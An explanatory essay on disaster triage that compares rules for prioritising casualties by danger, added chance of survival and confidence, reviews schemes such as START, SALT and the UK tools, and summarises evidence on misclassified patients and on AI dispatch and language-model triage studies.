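# Giving priority to the people one can most reliably save: disaster triage and AI decision rules

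## What does it mean to weight people by confidence of control?

To weight people by confidence of control is to choose whom to help based partly on how sure you can be that your help will change what happens to them. "Control" here means the power to change a person's outcome, not the control of AI systems. Suppose a medical team finds four badly hurt people at a collapsed building and has the staff and time to operate on only one. The others must wait for a second team, which may come too late. In choosing, the first team would consider how sure it is that operating would change each person's outcome. Disaster medicine openly applies a version of this idea in its "expectant" category, for living casualties whom rescuers judge unlikely to survive with the resources at hand. These people wait, with comfort care where possible. Designers of software that ranks people for ambulances, hospital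 care or social programs face the same problem.

The idea mixes several quantities, and a ranking by one of them can put a different person first than a ranking by another.

### Danger and added chance of survival

A person's danger is their chance of dying without help. Their added chance of survival is their chance of surviving with help minus their chance without it. Suppose one of the four casualties has a crushing head injury, and their chance of surviving is 0.02 without surgery and 0.06 with it. Their danger is 0.98 and their added chance is 0.04. Another is bleeding inside the abdomen, and their chance of surviving is 0.5 without surgery and 0.9 with it, so their danger is 0.5 and their added chance is 0.4. A team that always goes to the most endangered person would operate on the head injury, even though operating on the abdominal bleeding would add ten times as much to the patient's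 chance of survival.

Danger still matters because it limits how much treatment can add to a person's chance of survival. That chance can't rise above 1, so a person whose danger is 0.1 can gain at most 0.1. The actual gain depends on the injury and on what medicine can do for it.

The chance of surviving "without help" also needs careful definition. Christian (2019), in *Triage*, a review for intensive care doctors, uses "incremental benefit" to mean what a treatment adds over a later or less intensive one, and notes that the alternative is rarely no treatment at all. A patient who does not get an intensive care bed may still survive. At the collapsed building, then, the figure to subtract is each casualty's chance of surviving if they wait for the second team. If that team is twenty minutes away, immediate surgery adds much less for someone who can survive an hour without it. Christian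 also counts quality of life and the resources each patient uses as relevant to triage, so comparing patients on survival alone means assuming they are alike in both.

Statisticians who study social programs draw the same line between danger and added chance. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, write Y(0) for a person's outcome without treatment and Y(1) for the outcome with it. Baseline risk is how badly they expect the person to fare under Y(0), given the known facts X about that person. The treatment effect is

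τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

the average difference that treatment makes among people with the same known facts. If Y is 1 for survival and 0 for death, τ is the added chance of survival, and danger is 1 minus the expected value of Y(0).

Sharma and Wilder then asked whether the people at greatest baseline risk gain the most, using five randomized trials of capital grants to very poor families in India, a job training program, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and small school classes in Tennessee. In most of these trials, people at higher risk gained more on average, but gains varied widely in ways that baseline risk did not explain. None of the five outcomes was survival, so the finding applies to triage only by analogy. Still, it is a reason not to assume that help benefits the worst-off person most.

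Many programs rank people by risk anyway, because risk is easier to estimate than the effect of treatment. An agency can estimate baseline risk from records that predate the program. To estimate the effect, it has to compare treated people with untreated people, ideally in a randomized trial, because it can never observe the same person both with and without treatment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes this difficulty and adds that there can be strong moral reasons to put people at high risk first, even where others would benefit more.

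Treatment effect matters most for saving lives, but it is harder to estimate than risk. When Sharma and Wilder simulated very good estimates by giving their model part of the outcome data in advance, ranking by treatment effect did substantially better than ranking by risk. Most of the trials had too little data to produce estimates that accurate.

### How well supported an estimate is

Confidence is how well supported an estimate is, and a narrower plausible range means more confidence. A low estimate can still be confident. Ten thousand hospital records might show, for example, that surgery for a certain head injury raises the chance of survival by 0.04, give or take 0.01. A surgeon who has seen only two similar cases might guess that an operation raises it by 0.7 but admit that 0.2 would not be surprising, so that estimate is high but doubtful.

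Climate scientists have an official convention for separating likelihood from confidence. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) asked authors to report likelihood as a probability and to grade confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and the degree of agreement. They also told authors not to use "about as likely as not", the label for probabilities of 33 to 66%, to express a lack of knowledge. The same confusion can easily arise in triage, where an estimate of 0.5 may mean that half of a long series of such patients lived because of the treatment, or that nobody knows much about its effect.

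Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called ambiguity, a term that goes back to Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with red and black balls in a proportion the bettor does not know. Most people Ellsberg asked had no preference between the colors within each urn, but preferred to bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever color would win. In Ellsberg's account, ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information, and it can be high even when information is plentiful, if the sources conflict. Ellsberg also noted, importantly for triage, that the best estimate should already reflect any evidence about how likely something is. Lowering the estimate again because the evidence is weak needs a separate reason.

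Deep uncertainty goes further than ambiguity. The DMDU Society, an association of researchers and practitioners in this field, applies the term where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to consequences, the probabilities to use in it, or which consequences matter. Suppose the four casualties have breathed an unidentified gas, and the antidote to one possible poison worsens the effects of another. The team could still write down a range for the added chance, but the range would be a guess. Reassessment, which means repeating the sorting as conditions, information or resources change, sometimes helps, since a single blood test may identify the poison.

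### AI systems that face the choice

Ambulance dispatch is the closest match to the scene at the collapsed building. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a tool for choosing between patients at two Swedish dispatch centers. The trial covered situations where one ambulance came free while two or more low-priority patients were waiting. The tool marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. The ambulance went to the sickest patient, as measured by vital signs taken later, in 68.3% of cases with the tool and 62.5% without it, a borderline statistically significant difference. Random choice would have picked the sickest patient 55.7% of the time.

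The tool ranks patients roughly by how much danger they are in. Its score combines predictions such as abnormal findings on arrival, hospital admission and death within 30 days, but it does not estimate how much an earlier ambulance would change the outcome. The confidence marking was informative, since the model's top choice was the sickest patient 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low. Research on this use of AI is still sparse. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a 2026 scoping review, found three studies of dispatch prioritization.

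Outreach programs face a slower version of the problem when agencies use vulnerability scores to allocate housing services to homeless people, or schools use early-warning systems to identify struggling students. Automated vehicles have to make decisions much faster, and they distribute danger instead of help. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes an early design that combines minimizing overall risk with priority for the worst-off, equal treatment, responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk.

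Developers and researchers now also put medical triage questions to language models, and the results show how much a decision depends on something other than the estimated probability of an emergency. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models written cases and asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, then, in a separate query, for a recommendation. A recommendation can under-triage a patient, placing them in a less urgent category than their condition warrants, or over-triage them, placing them in a more urgent one. If a missed emergency is R times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the model should refer the patient whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/(1 + R), which is about 17% when R is 5 and about 9% when R is 10.

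Nearly all the models ranked the cases well, but their recommendations differed much more than their rankings, because each model behaved as though it had its own value of R when nobody had specified one. In an earlier test on the same cases, the consumer service ChatGPT Health had caught only about 48% of clear emergencies, while several models in the new study caught 94 to 100%. Yamin and colleagues attribute much, but not all, of that shortfall to an unstated preference against over-referral. These models judged one patient at a time, with no one else competing for the bed. When patients do compete, instructions can introduce other values. In one scenario from *ALIGN* (2025), a language model without special instructions treated an injured thief first because the thief's wounds were worse. When prompted to weigh moral desert, it treated the person who had tried to stop the thief.

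### Three rules, applied to two casualties

Even with good estimates, a rescue team needs a rule for choosing whom to help. Suppose the team can help only one of two casualties, A and B. A has spent hours under rubble, and the team cannot tell how much damage the pressure has done. Helping A would raise A's chance of survival by somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, with a best estimate of 0.5. B has abdominal bleeding, and helping B would raise B's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9, a well-established gain of 0.4.

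The simplest rule is to count each life equally, multiply it by the added chance, and help the person with the larger result. This is ordinary expected value, and it puts A first, by 0.5 to 0.4. A small added chance lowers a person's priority, as it should if the aim is to save as many people as possible, but doubt about the estimate makes no difference. The team would also choose A if A's 0.5 were as well established as B's 0.4.

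Choosing A gives up 0.3 of an expected life if the truth about A lies at the bottom of the range, and gains 0.5 if it lies at the top. If we assume for simplicity that only those two extremes are possible, A remains the better choice until the team thinks the bad extreme is more than 62.5% likely.

A confidence discount lowers a person's priority because the estimate of what help would do is doubtful, on top of any lowering for a small added chance. Formal theories of ambiguity offer several ways to do this, but a crude version shows the effect. Suppose the team scores each person by moving some fraction of the way from the best estimate down to the lowest plausible figure. B's score stays at about 0.4 because B's range is narrow. A's score falls from 0.5 towards 0.1, reaching 0.4 a quarter of the way down. With any heavier discount, B comes first. A team that insists on assurance uses the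 lowest plausible figure for each person, so it compares 0.1 for A with about 0.4 for B and chooses B.

A cutoff gives people below some estimated chance no claim on treatment for now. Christian describes intensive care protocols that, in a crisis, may exclude patients who seem to have little or no chance of surviving in the short term. Suppose the team at the collapsed building sets its cutoff at an added chance of 0.2. By best estimates, A and B both pass and the casualty with the head injury, at 0.04, does not. If another crew then took A and B away, a team that multiplies would turn to whoever had the highest added chance among those left, even if that were the casualty with the head injury. A team with a cutoff would leave that person waiting until someone reassessed the case or changed the cutoff. If the team applied the cutoff to the lowest plausible figure instead of the best estimate,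 it would also be discounting for low confidence, and A would fall below the cutoff too.

People confuse these rules because the same sentence can describe all of them. "We treated B because we couldn't be sure of saving A" might mean that A's added chance was small, that the estimate was uncertain, or that A fell below a cutoff. Only the second is true of A as described, and it changes the choice only if the team has decided to penalize uncertainty. Ranking by danger would not favor B either. If the team knows A's chance of survival without help, that chance is at most 0.1, because treatment might raise it by 0.9. A is then in greater danger than B and has the higher expected benefit, but a team that demands enough assurance would still choose B.

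This leads to an empirical dispute and an ethical one. The empirical dispute is over whether rescuers or machines can estimate added chances well enough to act on them. B's well-established 0.4 may come from patients in a fully staffed hospital, which would make it less reliable at a disaster site than it looks. The ethical dispute, which better data would narrow but not settle, is over whether doubt about an estimate should count against the person concerned. If it should, A waits because of what the team does not know, and people with rare injuries or thin medical records are likely to wait more often than others.

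## How do disaster triage schemes decide whom to set aside?

Triage means sorting patients by priority when there are too many to treat at once. Lee (2010), in *Disaster and Mass Casualty Triage*, traces battlefield triage to Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French military surgeon whose memoirs of 1812 describe treating the most severely wounded first, without waiting for the battle to end. Larrey ranked soldiers by how much danger they were in. In 1846 the British surgeon John Wilson proposed a rule closer to ranking them by how much treatment would improve their chance of survival. Surgeons would start with those most likely to benefit from immediate treatment and put off both the lightly wounded and the most severely wounded.

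Wilson's rule sets some living people aside because treatment probably won't save them. Armies have also sorted their wounded for other purposes. In the First World War, American surgeons first treated the soldiers who could return to combat quickly, to maintain the fighting force. In Korea and Vietnam, fast transport let medics concentrate on evacuating the wounded instead of treating them on the spot, so a soldier's prospects depended partly on whether a helicopter was free.

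Civilian schemes came later. START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) originated in Orange County, California, in the 1980s and became the de facto American standard, although Lee notes little evidence of how well it worked. Most schemes now use four or five categories, marked with colored tags. British responders also use priority numbers.

| Category | Usual color | UK label | Who belongs in it |
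|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Red | P1 | People whose lives are in danger and who need treatment now |
| Delayed | Yellow | P2 | People who need treatment soon but can wait a short while |
| Minimal | Green | P3 | People with minor injuries, usually able to walk |
| Expectant | Gray, blue or black | P4 or "P1 Hold" | Living people unlikely to survive given current resources |
| Dead | Black | Dead | People who do not breathe after a rescuer opens the airway |

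Colors for the expectant category vary because some schemes have no such category and others combine it with the category for the dead. Lee's list uses a single black tag for both the dead and people whom rescuers cannot save with the resources they have, so a helper who sees a black tag may walk past someone who is still alive.

### One casualty under three schemes

Suppose rescuers at the collapsed building from the previous section find a fifth person, unconscious with a head injury. This person's chance of survival is 0.7 if a neurosurgeon operates within the hour and 0.1 without surgery. The person is not bleeding heavily, has a pulse at the wrist, and breathes 20 times a minute once a rescuer tilts the head back to open the airway.

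A rescuer using START first sends everyone who can walk to a separate area and classes them as minimal. The rescuer then checks whether each remaining person is breathing and, if not, opens the airway. An adult who still does not breathe gets a black tag, and a person who starts breathing only then gets a red (immediate) one. People who were already breathing get a red tag if they take more than 30 breaths a minute or have no pulse at the wrist. Last, the rescuer gives the others a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand". Those who can follow it are classed as delayed, and those who cannot are immediate. The fifth casualty cannot, so they get a red tag even if they were breathing before the rescuer arrived.

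CareFlight, a scheme named after an Australian air medical service, reaches the same result in fewer steps. After separating out the people who can walk, the rescuer checks whether each of the others obeys commands. Those who obey are immediate if they have no pulse at the wrist and urgent (CareFlight's word for delayed) if they have one. For those who don't, the rescuer opens the airway and checks for breathing. Anyone who breathes is immediate, and the rest are "unsalvageable". The fifth casualty breathes and is therefore immediate.

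SALT stands for sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, and treatment or transport. Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Mass Casualty Triage*, describe how an American committee built it after reviewing nine existing schemes and finding that none had enough evidence to serve as a national standard. The rescuer first asks everyone who can walk to move to a set place, then asks the rest to wave. The rescuer then assesses people individually, starting with those who lie still or are obviously bleeding heavily.

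Next, the rescuer carries out quick interventions if they have the training and supplies. They can control major bleeding, open the airway, release air trapped under pressure in the chest, inject an antidote, or give a child two rescue breaths. Anyone still not breathing is classed as dead. For those who are breathing, the flowchart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage* has four checks: whether the person obeys commands or moves purposefully, has a pulse in a limb, is free of breathing distress, and has any major bleeding under control. A person who passes all four is classed as delayed, or as minimal if the injuries are minor.

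The fifth casualty fails the first check. When someone fails even one check, the rescuer asks whether they are "likely to survive given current resources", a question that START and CareFlight don't include. The rescuer classifies the person as immediate if the answer is yes and expectant if it is no. After a car crash near a hospital with a free operating room, the fifth casualty is immediate. After a building collapse with thirty casualties and four ambulances, a person with the same injury may have no realistic way of reaching a neurosurgeon within the hour, which would make them expectant.

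### Fixed signs and judgments about survival

START gives a black tag to an adult who doesn't breathe even with an open airway, a physical sign that a rescuer can check in seconds. Two rescuers who follow the steps correctly should agree, and the number of ambulances doesn't affect the result. But the rule relies on an estimate that such a patient will almost certainly die without a resuscitation effort that the rescuers cannot spare.

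The children's version of the scheme makes that estimate easier to see. JumpSTART, as set out in NHS England's *Clinical guidelines for major incidents and mass casualty events* (2020), includes five rescue breaths for a child who has stopped breathing but still has a pulse, a step that adults don't get. In children, breathing usually fails before circulation does, so a few breaths may be enough to restart breathing. The designers changed the rule for children, who are more likely than adults to survive after they stop breathing.

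Descriptions of the expectant category are often broader than the steps that lead to it. No path through START gives a breathing person a black tag, yet Lee's description of that tag includes living people with injuries too extensive to treat. The English guidelines have the same mismatch. Their JumpSTART chart places a breathing but unresponsive child in Priority 1, while their list of categories gives "massive head injury" as an example of Priority 4, expectant, so two careful rescuers using the guidelines could tag the same child differently.

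SALT avoids that mismatch by making the judgment about survival an explicit step, but it sets no numerical threshold for "likely." Lerner and colleagues write that the definition should change with the size of the incident, the available resources, and the rescuer's training and comfort with the category. Classification can therefore differ between rescuers on the same day, as well as between days.

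The SALT question is also about the chance of surviving with help, but saving the most lives depends on how much help adds to that chance. Surgery that raises someone's chance from zero to 0.4 adds as much as surgery that raises casualty B's, in the previous section, from 0.5 to 0.9. Yet a rescuer who read the question literally could class the first person as expectant, because someone with a 0.4 chance is not "likely to survive". Rescuers may well read the question more generously, since the committee's stated purpose was to concentrate on people who are potentially salvageable.

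American medical planners have spelled out in more detail how resources should change a patient's category, in guidance for the first four days after a nuclear explosion in a city. They describe four levels of resources, from normal to poor. At the two lowest levels, people with moderate life-threatening injuries come before people with severe ones, which reverses the usual order of urgency. At the lowest level, resources are too scarce to treat even all the moderate cases. Serious burns over more than 20% of the body lower a person's priority by at least one category, so someone whose other injuries would put them in the immediate category can become delayed or expectant. The planners call the 20% line somewhat arbitrary and leave room for clinical judgment.

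### Schemes that keep the decision from the first rescuer

Judging a stranger's chance of survival in a few seconds is hard, and several schemes don't require the first rescuer to do it. In SALT, Lerner and colleagues let first responders who find the judgment too difficult tag the person as immediate instead of expectant until someone with more advanced training arrives.

In Germany, doctors work alongside paramedics at emergency scenes, and only a doctor may legally decide to withhold lifesaving treatment. In *Evaluation of a novel algorithm for primary mass casualty triage by paramedics*, Wolf, Bigalke and colleagues (2014) tested ASAV (its German initials), a scheme designed around that rule in the Amberg and Schwandorf area of Bavaria. Paramedics may use black only for people with definite signs of death, such as decapitation or destruction of the torso. They assign everyone else with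 impaired vital functions to red, including people who have stopped breathing. An emergency doctor then sorts everyone again.

The fifth casualty is red under ASAV, and so is the person with the crushing head injury, whose chance of survival would rise only from 0.02 to 0.06 with surgery. The drawback is that the red group is larger, and until the doctor arrives, people whom a surgeon could save wait alongside people who will probably die anyway. A case from Wolf and colleagues' study shows why doctors might want to keep this decision for themselves. The researchers tested paramedics and volunteers on dummies with written descriptions of their injuries, and three experts set the correct category for each dummy in advance. The experts could not agree whether one dummy was red or black, even with a complete written description and no time pressure, so the researchers accepted both answers.

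Under ASAV, and under SALT when a first responder withholds the expectant category, a person whose prospects are uncertain moves up to red, whereas a confidence discount would move them down the list. Someone is supposed to be set aside only on a confident judgment that their chances are low, or on a sign that leaves no doubt. The schemes differ mainly in who has to be confident in that judgment.

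### The current rules in the United Kingdom

The UK has two main triage tools, both introduced in 2023. Any responder, including police officers and firefighters, can use Ten Second Triage. The Major Incident Triage Tool, or MITT, is for health service staff, who normally switch to it once they have sorted everyone with the first tool and moved casualties to a collection point. Neither tool has an expectant category.

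NHS England's *Ten Second Triage tool* requires no measurements. People who can walk are P3. Of the others, anyone with severe bleeding is P1, and the responder stops the bleeding before moving on. Anyone else who can talk is P1 if they have a penetrating wound to the torso and P2 if they don't. If a person cannot talk, the responder opens the airway, checks for breathing and rolls them into the recovery position. Anyone who is breathing is P1, and anyone who isn't gets a silver band marked "Not Breathing".

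The silver band replaces the "dead" tag of other schemes. The National Ambulance Resilience Unit's *Ten Second Triage (TST)* (2023), the training manual for responders without clinical training, explains why. Some people at a disaster go into cardiac arrest because of a heart attack or a crush injury, and a small number of them may respond to basic life support, but nobody can identify the cause in ten seconds. Families of people who died in earlier incidents had raised the same concern at inquests and public inquiries. The band therefore shows only the result of a breathing check, not whether the person can be saved.

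Responders still set these people aside when too few people are available to help. They open the person's airway, place them on their side, as they would an unconscious P1 casualty, and move on. They do this because stopping severe bleeding and opening airways will save more people in those first minutes. If enough responders or capable bystanders are present, some of them should start resuscitation. Later, a health professional reassesses everyone with a silver band and either upgrades them to P1 or recognizes them as dead and attaches a signed, dated and timed black tag.

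The manual's two grounds for the black tag are that further resuscitation would be futile or that the resources needed for any chance of success are unavailable. The second is a judgment much like SALT's, but it applies only to people who have stopped breathing.

Speed is the main argument for keeping prognosis out of the first pass. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a mock attack with 37 casualties, most of them played by actors. Teams using Ten Second Triage took about 10 seconds per casualty, while an ambulance team using MITT alone took about 40. The last casualty who needed an urgent intervention, such as a tourniquet, received it after 23 minutes with MITT and within 7 minutes in every run with the faster tool. The MITT figure comes from a single run, and all the responders entered the scene together, which rarely happens in a real emergency.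 Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that adding any step to the first pass, including a judgment about survival, could delay treatment for people who are bleeding.

NHS England's *NHS Major Incident Triage Tool (MITT)* is slower because it includes breathing and heart rates. It classes a breathing person who does not respond to a voice as P1, which again covers the fifth casualty. A person who doesn't breathe after a rescuer opens the airway is classed as dead, with a possible exception for children under 12 who have been under water or have inhaled smoke, who may get five rescue breaths if resources allow.

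So a paramedic who follows either tool cannot class a breathing person as expectant. Under NHS England's *Concept of operations for managing mass casualties* (July 21, 2026), the decision to introduce that category may come from the national "clinical cell". This group consists of the duty clinical director, members of NHS England's standing clinical panel on emergency preparedness and response, and any specialists they need. NHS England allows the category only while health service resources are overwhelmed, for a limited time and under continual review.

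This arrangement makes the decision to set people aside a public policy for the whole incident, with named officials responsible for it. The category is unlikely to be used in the first minutes, because the clinical cell forms only after someone has declared a mass casualty incident and notified the national duty officer. Once the cell approves the category, someone at the scene must still decide which casualties belong in it. NHS England says it is still refining the procedure for ambulance crews. For the category itself, it refers staff to the 2020 clinical guidelines, which predate both triage tools.

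Those guidelines have their own label, "P1 Hold", for people at the scene who are unlikely to survive their injuries. They are more specific about decisions in hospital. There, NHS England prefers two senior clinicians, ideally a surgeon and an anesthetist, to decide together whether a patient should have active treatment or palliation, which is care that relieves suffering without trying to cure. According to the guidelines, a shortage of resources may lead the clinicians to choose palliation earlier than they would for a single patient on an ordinary day.

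### Comfort care, reassessment and upgrading

A person classed as expectant is still a patient. Under the English guidelines, staff move people on "P1 Hold" to a suitable area and make them comfortable. The American nuclear planners go further and accept that responders may use some supplies to relieve pain in people they do not expect to survive, even when those supplies could have helped save others.

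The SALT committee wanted responders to reassess expectant patients frequently as resources become available, and to change their category when appropriate. It chose gray for the tag partly so that responders could find these patients again. Some places already used blue for people who needed decontamination, and black would have made it hard to tell living patients from the dead.

An upgrade can be justified if the patient improves, more resources arrive, or someone with better training judges the injury differently. Suppose the fifth casualty is expectant because no surgeon is within reach, and twenty minutes later a helicopter lands that can get them to an operating room within the hour. Their chance of survival with the available resources is back to 0.7, and they should become immediate. If the helicopter arrives after three hours instead, the patient may no longer be able to benefit.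 Reassessment has to be frequent enough to catch such changes while treatment can still help.

The schemes are vague about how often to reassess patients. Lerner and colleagues set no interval for expectant patients. The National Ambulance Resilience Unit suggests about every 15 minutes as a starting point for all casualties still waiting at the scene, with an earlier check whenever someone's condition changes or no longer matches their triage band. Reassessment can also lead to less treatment. Under the English hospital guidelines, clinicians should consider palliation as well as more intensive care when circumstances change, for example when a transfer is delayed.

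All this takes staff, who are scarcest when the expectant category is in use. A rescuer who goes back to check a dying patient can't treat someone else at the same time. The rules depend on the first wave of sorting ending and more helpers arriving, as usually happens after a single explosion or crash. Lerner and colleagues warn that SALT will not work for a large biological attack, in which patients fall ill in many places over a long period.

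### What rescuers do in real emergencies

Rescuers often do not use these schemes. Ryan and colleagues surveyed emergency medical workers in 2018 and found that formal triage was much less common in real mass casualty incidents (16.3%) than in training (68.7%). American ambulance crews seldom face such incidents outside drills, so most have little chance to practice triage under pressure.

For a 2024 special operations review, researchers surveyed military medics about 29 mass casualty events, most of them caused by explosions. In 28 of the events, the medics sorted the living into just two groups, which they called "urgent" and "non-urgent", "stable" and "unstable", or "dying now" and "dying later". They never used colored tags. Medics from three branches of the military arrived at the same split even though they had never met or trained together. They controlled bleeding or opened airways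 in 27 of the events, so they had not skipped treatment to save time.

None of those 28 teams used an expectant category. The remaining team used NATO's four-category system, which puts expectant and dead patients in the same category. The survey recorded how medics sorted people into groups but not the order in which they treated people within each group, so it doesn't prove that medics on the 28 teams treated everyone with equal effort. A medic alone with two urgent patients would still have had to choose whom to treat first, and may have chosen the one who seemed more likely to live without labeling the other expectant.

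The conditions also differed from those of a large civilian disaster. Military medics often had aircraft to take the wounded to a hospital, and in over a third of the events evacuation needed no intermediate stops. Medics who expect a quick evacuation have less reason to set anyone aside. The review is therefore stronger evidence that rescuers prefer simple categories than that they can always do without an expectant category.

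An informal choice of this kind may save time, but it leaves the patient without the protections of the formal category. If nobody has marked a person as expectant, the next team does not know that someone has already judged their chances, and has no particular reason to recheck that judgment.

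## How often are people classed as beyond saving in fact savable?

When rescuers set someone aside and that person dies, nobody learns whether treatment would have worked. Researchers therefore take the records of injured people who received ordinary hospital treatment, work out which category a triage scheme would have put each of them in, and check who lived. In the largest such study, for most schemes, about 10% of the people who would have received a black tag survived. For one scheme, 41% did. There is almost no evidence from real disasters.

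Most of this research concerns black tags that depend on a fixed sign, such as not breathing after a rescuer opens the airway. SALT's expectant category depends on a rescuer's judgment about survival. That judgment is hard to reconstruct from a hospital record, so researchers know even less about how often it is wrong.

### How researchers test a triage scheme

To judge whether a patient was put in the wrong category, researchers need a reference standard, a separate definition of the right category. They may use whether the patient died, which treatments the patient needed, or what a group of experts decided. If the reference standard places a group of people in a category, sensitivity is the share of them whom the scheme also places there. Specificity is the share of everyone else whom the scheme keeps out of that category.

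Suppose 1,000 injured people reach a hospital and 20 of them die. A triage scheme would have given black tags to 15 of the people who died and 10 of those who lived. With death as the reference standard, the black tag has a sensitivity of 75% (15/20) and a specificity of 99% (970/980). Yet 40% of the people with black tags (10 of 25) survived. Specificity is high because it counts hundreds of people with minor injuries whom no scheme would have tagged black. It can therefore hide the share of survivors among people with black tags, which is the figure that matters here.

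Researchers also report the area under the curve, which measures how well a scheme ranks people. When death is the outcome, this area is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a more serious rating than a randomly chosen patient who lived, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### Survivors with black tags

In *Head-to-Head Comparison of Disaster Triage Methods in Pediatric, Adult, and Geriatric Patients*, Cross and Cicero (2013) applied six methods to 530,695 records from the American National Trauma Data Bank. The methods were START, the New York City Fire Department's modified version of it, CareFlight, two versions of the Sacco score, which is a numerical scale, and the Glasgow Coma Scale, which hospitals routinely use to measure consciousness. The registry does not record everything a rescuer would check at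 the scene, so the researchers approximated each method from the available data and had experts review the approximations. They then compared the results with deaths before hospital discharge.

The Sacco score predicted death best, with an area under the curve of 0.883. The 95% confidence interval was narrow (0.880 to 0.885) because the registry is large, but it does not account for the possibility that these patients may not resemble disaster casualties. *Management of mass casualty incidents* (Suda, Franke and colleagues, 2025), a review written for the German guideline on severe injuries, reports values of about 0.85 for START, the New York version and CareFlight. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which was not designed for disasters, reached 0.825.

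CareFlight and START were therefore almost equally good at ranking patients, but survival among those they would have tagged black differed greatly. It was 41% for CareFlight, compared with about 10% for the other disaster methods. The area under the curve reflects the ranking across all categories, so a scheme can do well on it and still set the threshold for its black tag in the wrong place. CareFlight was even the best of the six for burn victims.

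As written, both schemes reserve the black tag for people who do not breathe after a rescuer opens the airway. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the researchers translated each scheme into registry data, and a rescuer using CareFlight at a real scene might get a better result than 41%.

All these patients had ordinary full care. They were mostly hurt alone or in small groups, and an ambulance, a surgical team and an intensive care bed were available if they needed them. So the 10% and the 41% show how many people with the tag could be saved with such care. The share would be lower after an earthquake with thirty casualties and four ambulances, where some of the same people would have died whatever their tag. Still, the figures show that a black tag is poor evidence that someone is beyond saving once resources are no longer short, so reassessment is important.

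The 10% may also overestimate survival among everyone a rescuer would tag black. Hospital registries tend to miss people who die before reaching the hospital, and those people are especially likely to have stopped breathing at the scene. Including them would lower the share of survivors in the black group.

### Children and older people

Results from adults may not apply to children, whose normal pulse and breathing rates change with age. In *Prehospital Disaster Triage Does Not Predict Pediatric Outcomes*, Cicero, Santillanes and colleagues (2021) tested START, its New York version and CareFlight on 31,093 injured patients under 16. Their reference standard, based on deaths, types of injury, hospital admissions and surgery, placed 601 children (1.9%) in the black category. CareFlight had the highest sensitivity for that category, at 83%.

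That result alone does not make CareFlight the safest choice for deciding whom to set aside, since 41% of the people it tagged black survived. A scheme that hands out black tags freely will include most of the people who die, but also more people who live. High sensitivity is an advantage when a category brings someone treatment, but when the category takes treatment away, missing some of the people who will die usually does less harm than tagging people who would live, although it uses up resources.

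None of the three schemes predicted well which children would need surgery or a hospital stay. For the immediate category, sensitivity ranged from 50% to 56%, so the schemes missed almost half of the children who most needed fast treatment.

Triage schemes also predict death much less accurately in older patients. Suda and colleagues include a study of 195,709 trauma patients in which START's area under the curve for predicting death was 0.80 among people aged 16 to 64 and 0.62 among people aged 65 or over. CareFlight's fell from 0.79 to 0.61. Both schemes rely on signs such as breathing and consciousness, which were only somewhat better than guessing at separating older patients who would die from those who would live. A rescuer who is as confident in these predictions for older patients as for younger ones is therefore overconfident about the older patients.

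### A train crash in California

In April 2002 a commuter train carrying 262 people hit a freight train head-on in Orange County. Paramedics sorted the casualties with START, which had originated in the county two decades earlier. In *Does START Triage Work?*, Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009) reviewed 148 patients' hospital records to see whether the tags were right. They counted patients as truly immediate if they met criteria for life-threatening conditions within six hours of reaching the hospital. Other patients counted as delayed if they stayed for at least 24 hours, and as minor if they did not.

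| Category | Paramedics' tags | Category by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate (red) | 22 | 2 |
| Delayed (yellow) | 68 | 26 |
| Minor (green) | 58 | 120 |

The tag matched the outcome for 66 patients, an accuracy of 44.6%. Paramedics over-triaged 79 patients and under-triaged three, none of whom needed intensive treatment. Only two patients were in real danger, and both had red tags. That gives a sensitivity of 100%, with a confidence interval from about 16% to 100% because the number is so small. One of the two died on arrival and the other about six weeks later.

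In the best-known test of START in a real disaster, paramedics gave only one black tag, so Kahn and colleagues left that category out of their analysis. Their study therefore provides no information about the people START classes as beyond saving.

It does show how differently a scheme can work in practice. Records describe seven of the over-triaged patients as walking at the scene, which START classes as minor. Paramedics also seem to have treated people strapped to backboards as unable to walk. These errors gave people more urgent care than they needed. If rescuers are just as cautious about black tags, they may set aside fewer savable people than a computer that follows the steps exactly, but a single black tag is not enough evidence to confirm this.

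### What overall accuracy leaves out

START looks better across many studies than it did in Orange County. *METASTART* (2021), a meta-analysis of 32 studies, found that START had an overall accuracy of 73%, over-triaging 14% of people and under-triaging 10%. Accuracy in individual studies ranged from 27% to 99%, so the average describes no particular setting well. *METASTART* concluded that START was not accurate enough to be a reliable disaster triage tool.

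Overall accuracy mostly reflects the common categories. *Comparing the Accuracy of Mass Casualty Triage Systems in a Pediatric Population* examined four schemes, and the most frequent mistake under each was to class a child as minimal when the reference standard called for delayed. Correcting all those mistakes could raise a scheme's accuracy considerably without changing which savable people it classes as beyond saving.

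Other reviews combine the expectant group with other categories. Marcussen, Bräuner and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of prehospital triage systems for mass casualty incidents*, pooled registry studies that separated critically injured patients from everyone else. START identified about 58% of the critically injured and the Triage Sieve, a British scheme, about 35%. The critically injured can include both people whom surgery would save and people whom nothing would save, so these figures don't measure how well either scheme distinguishes between them.

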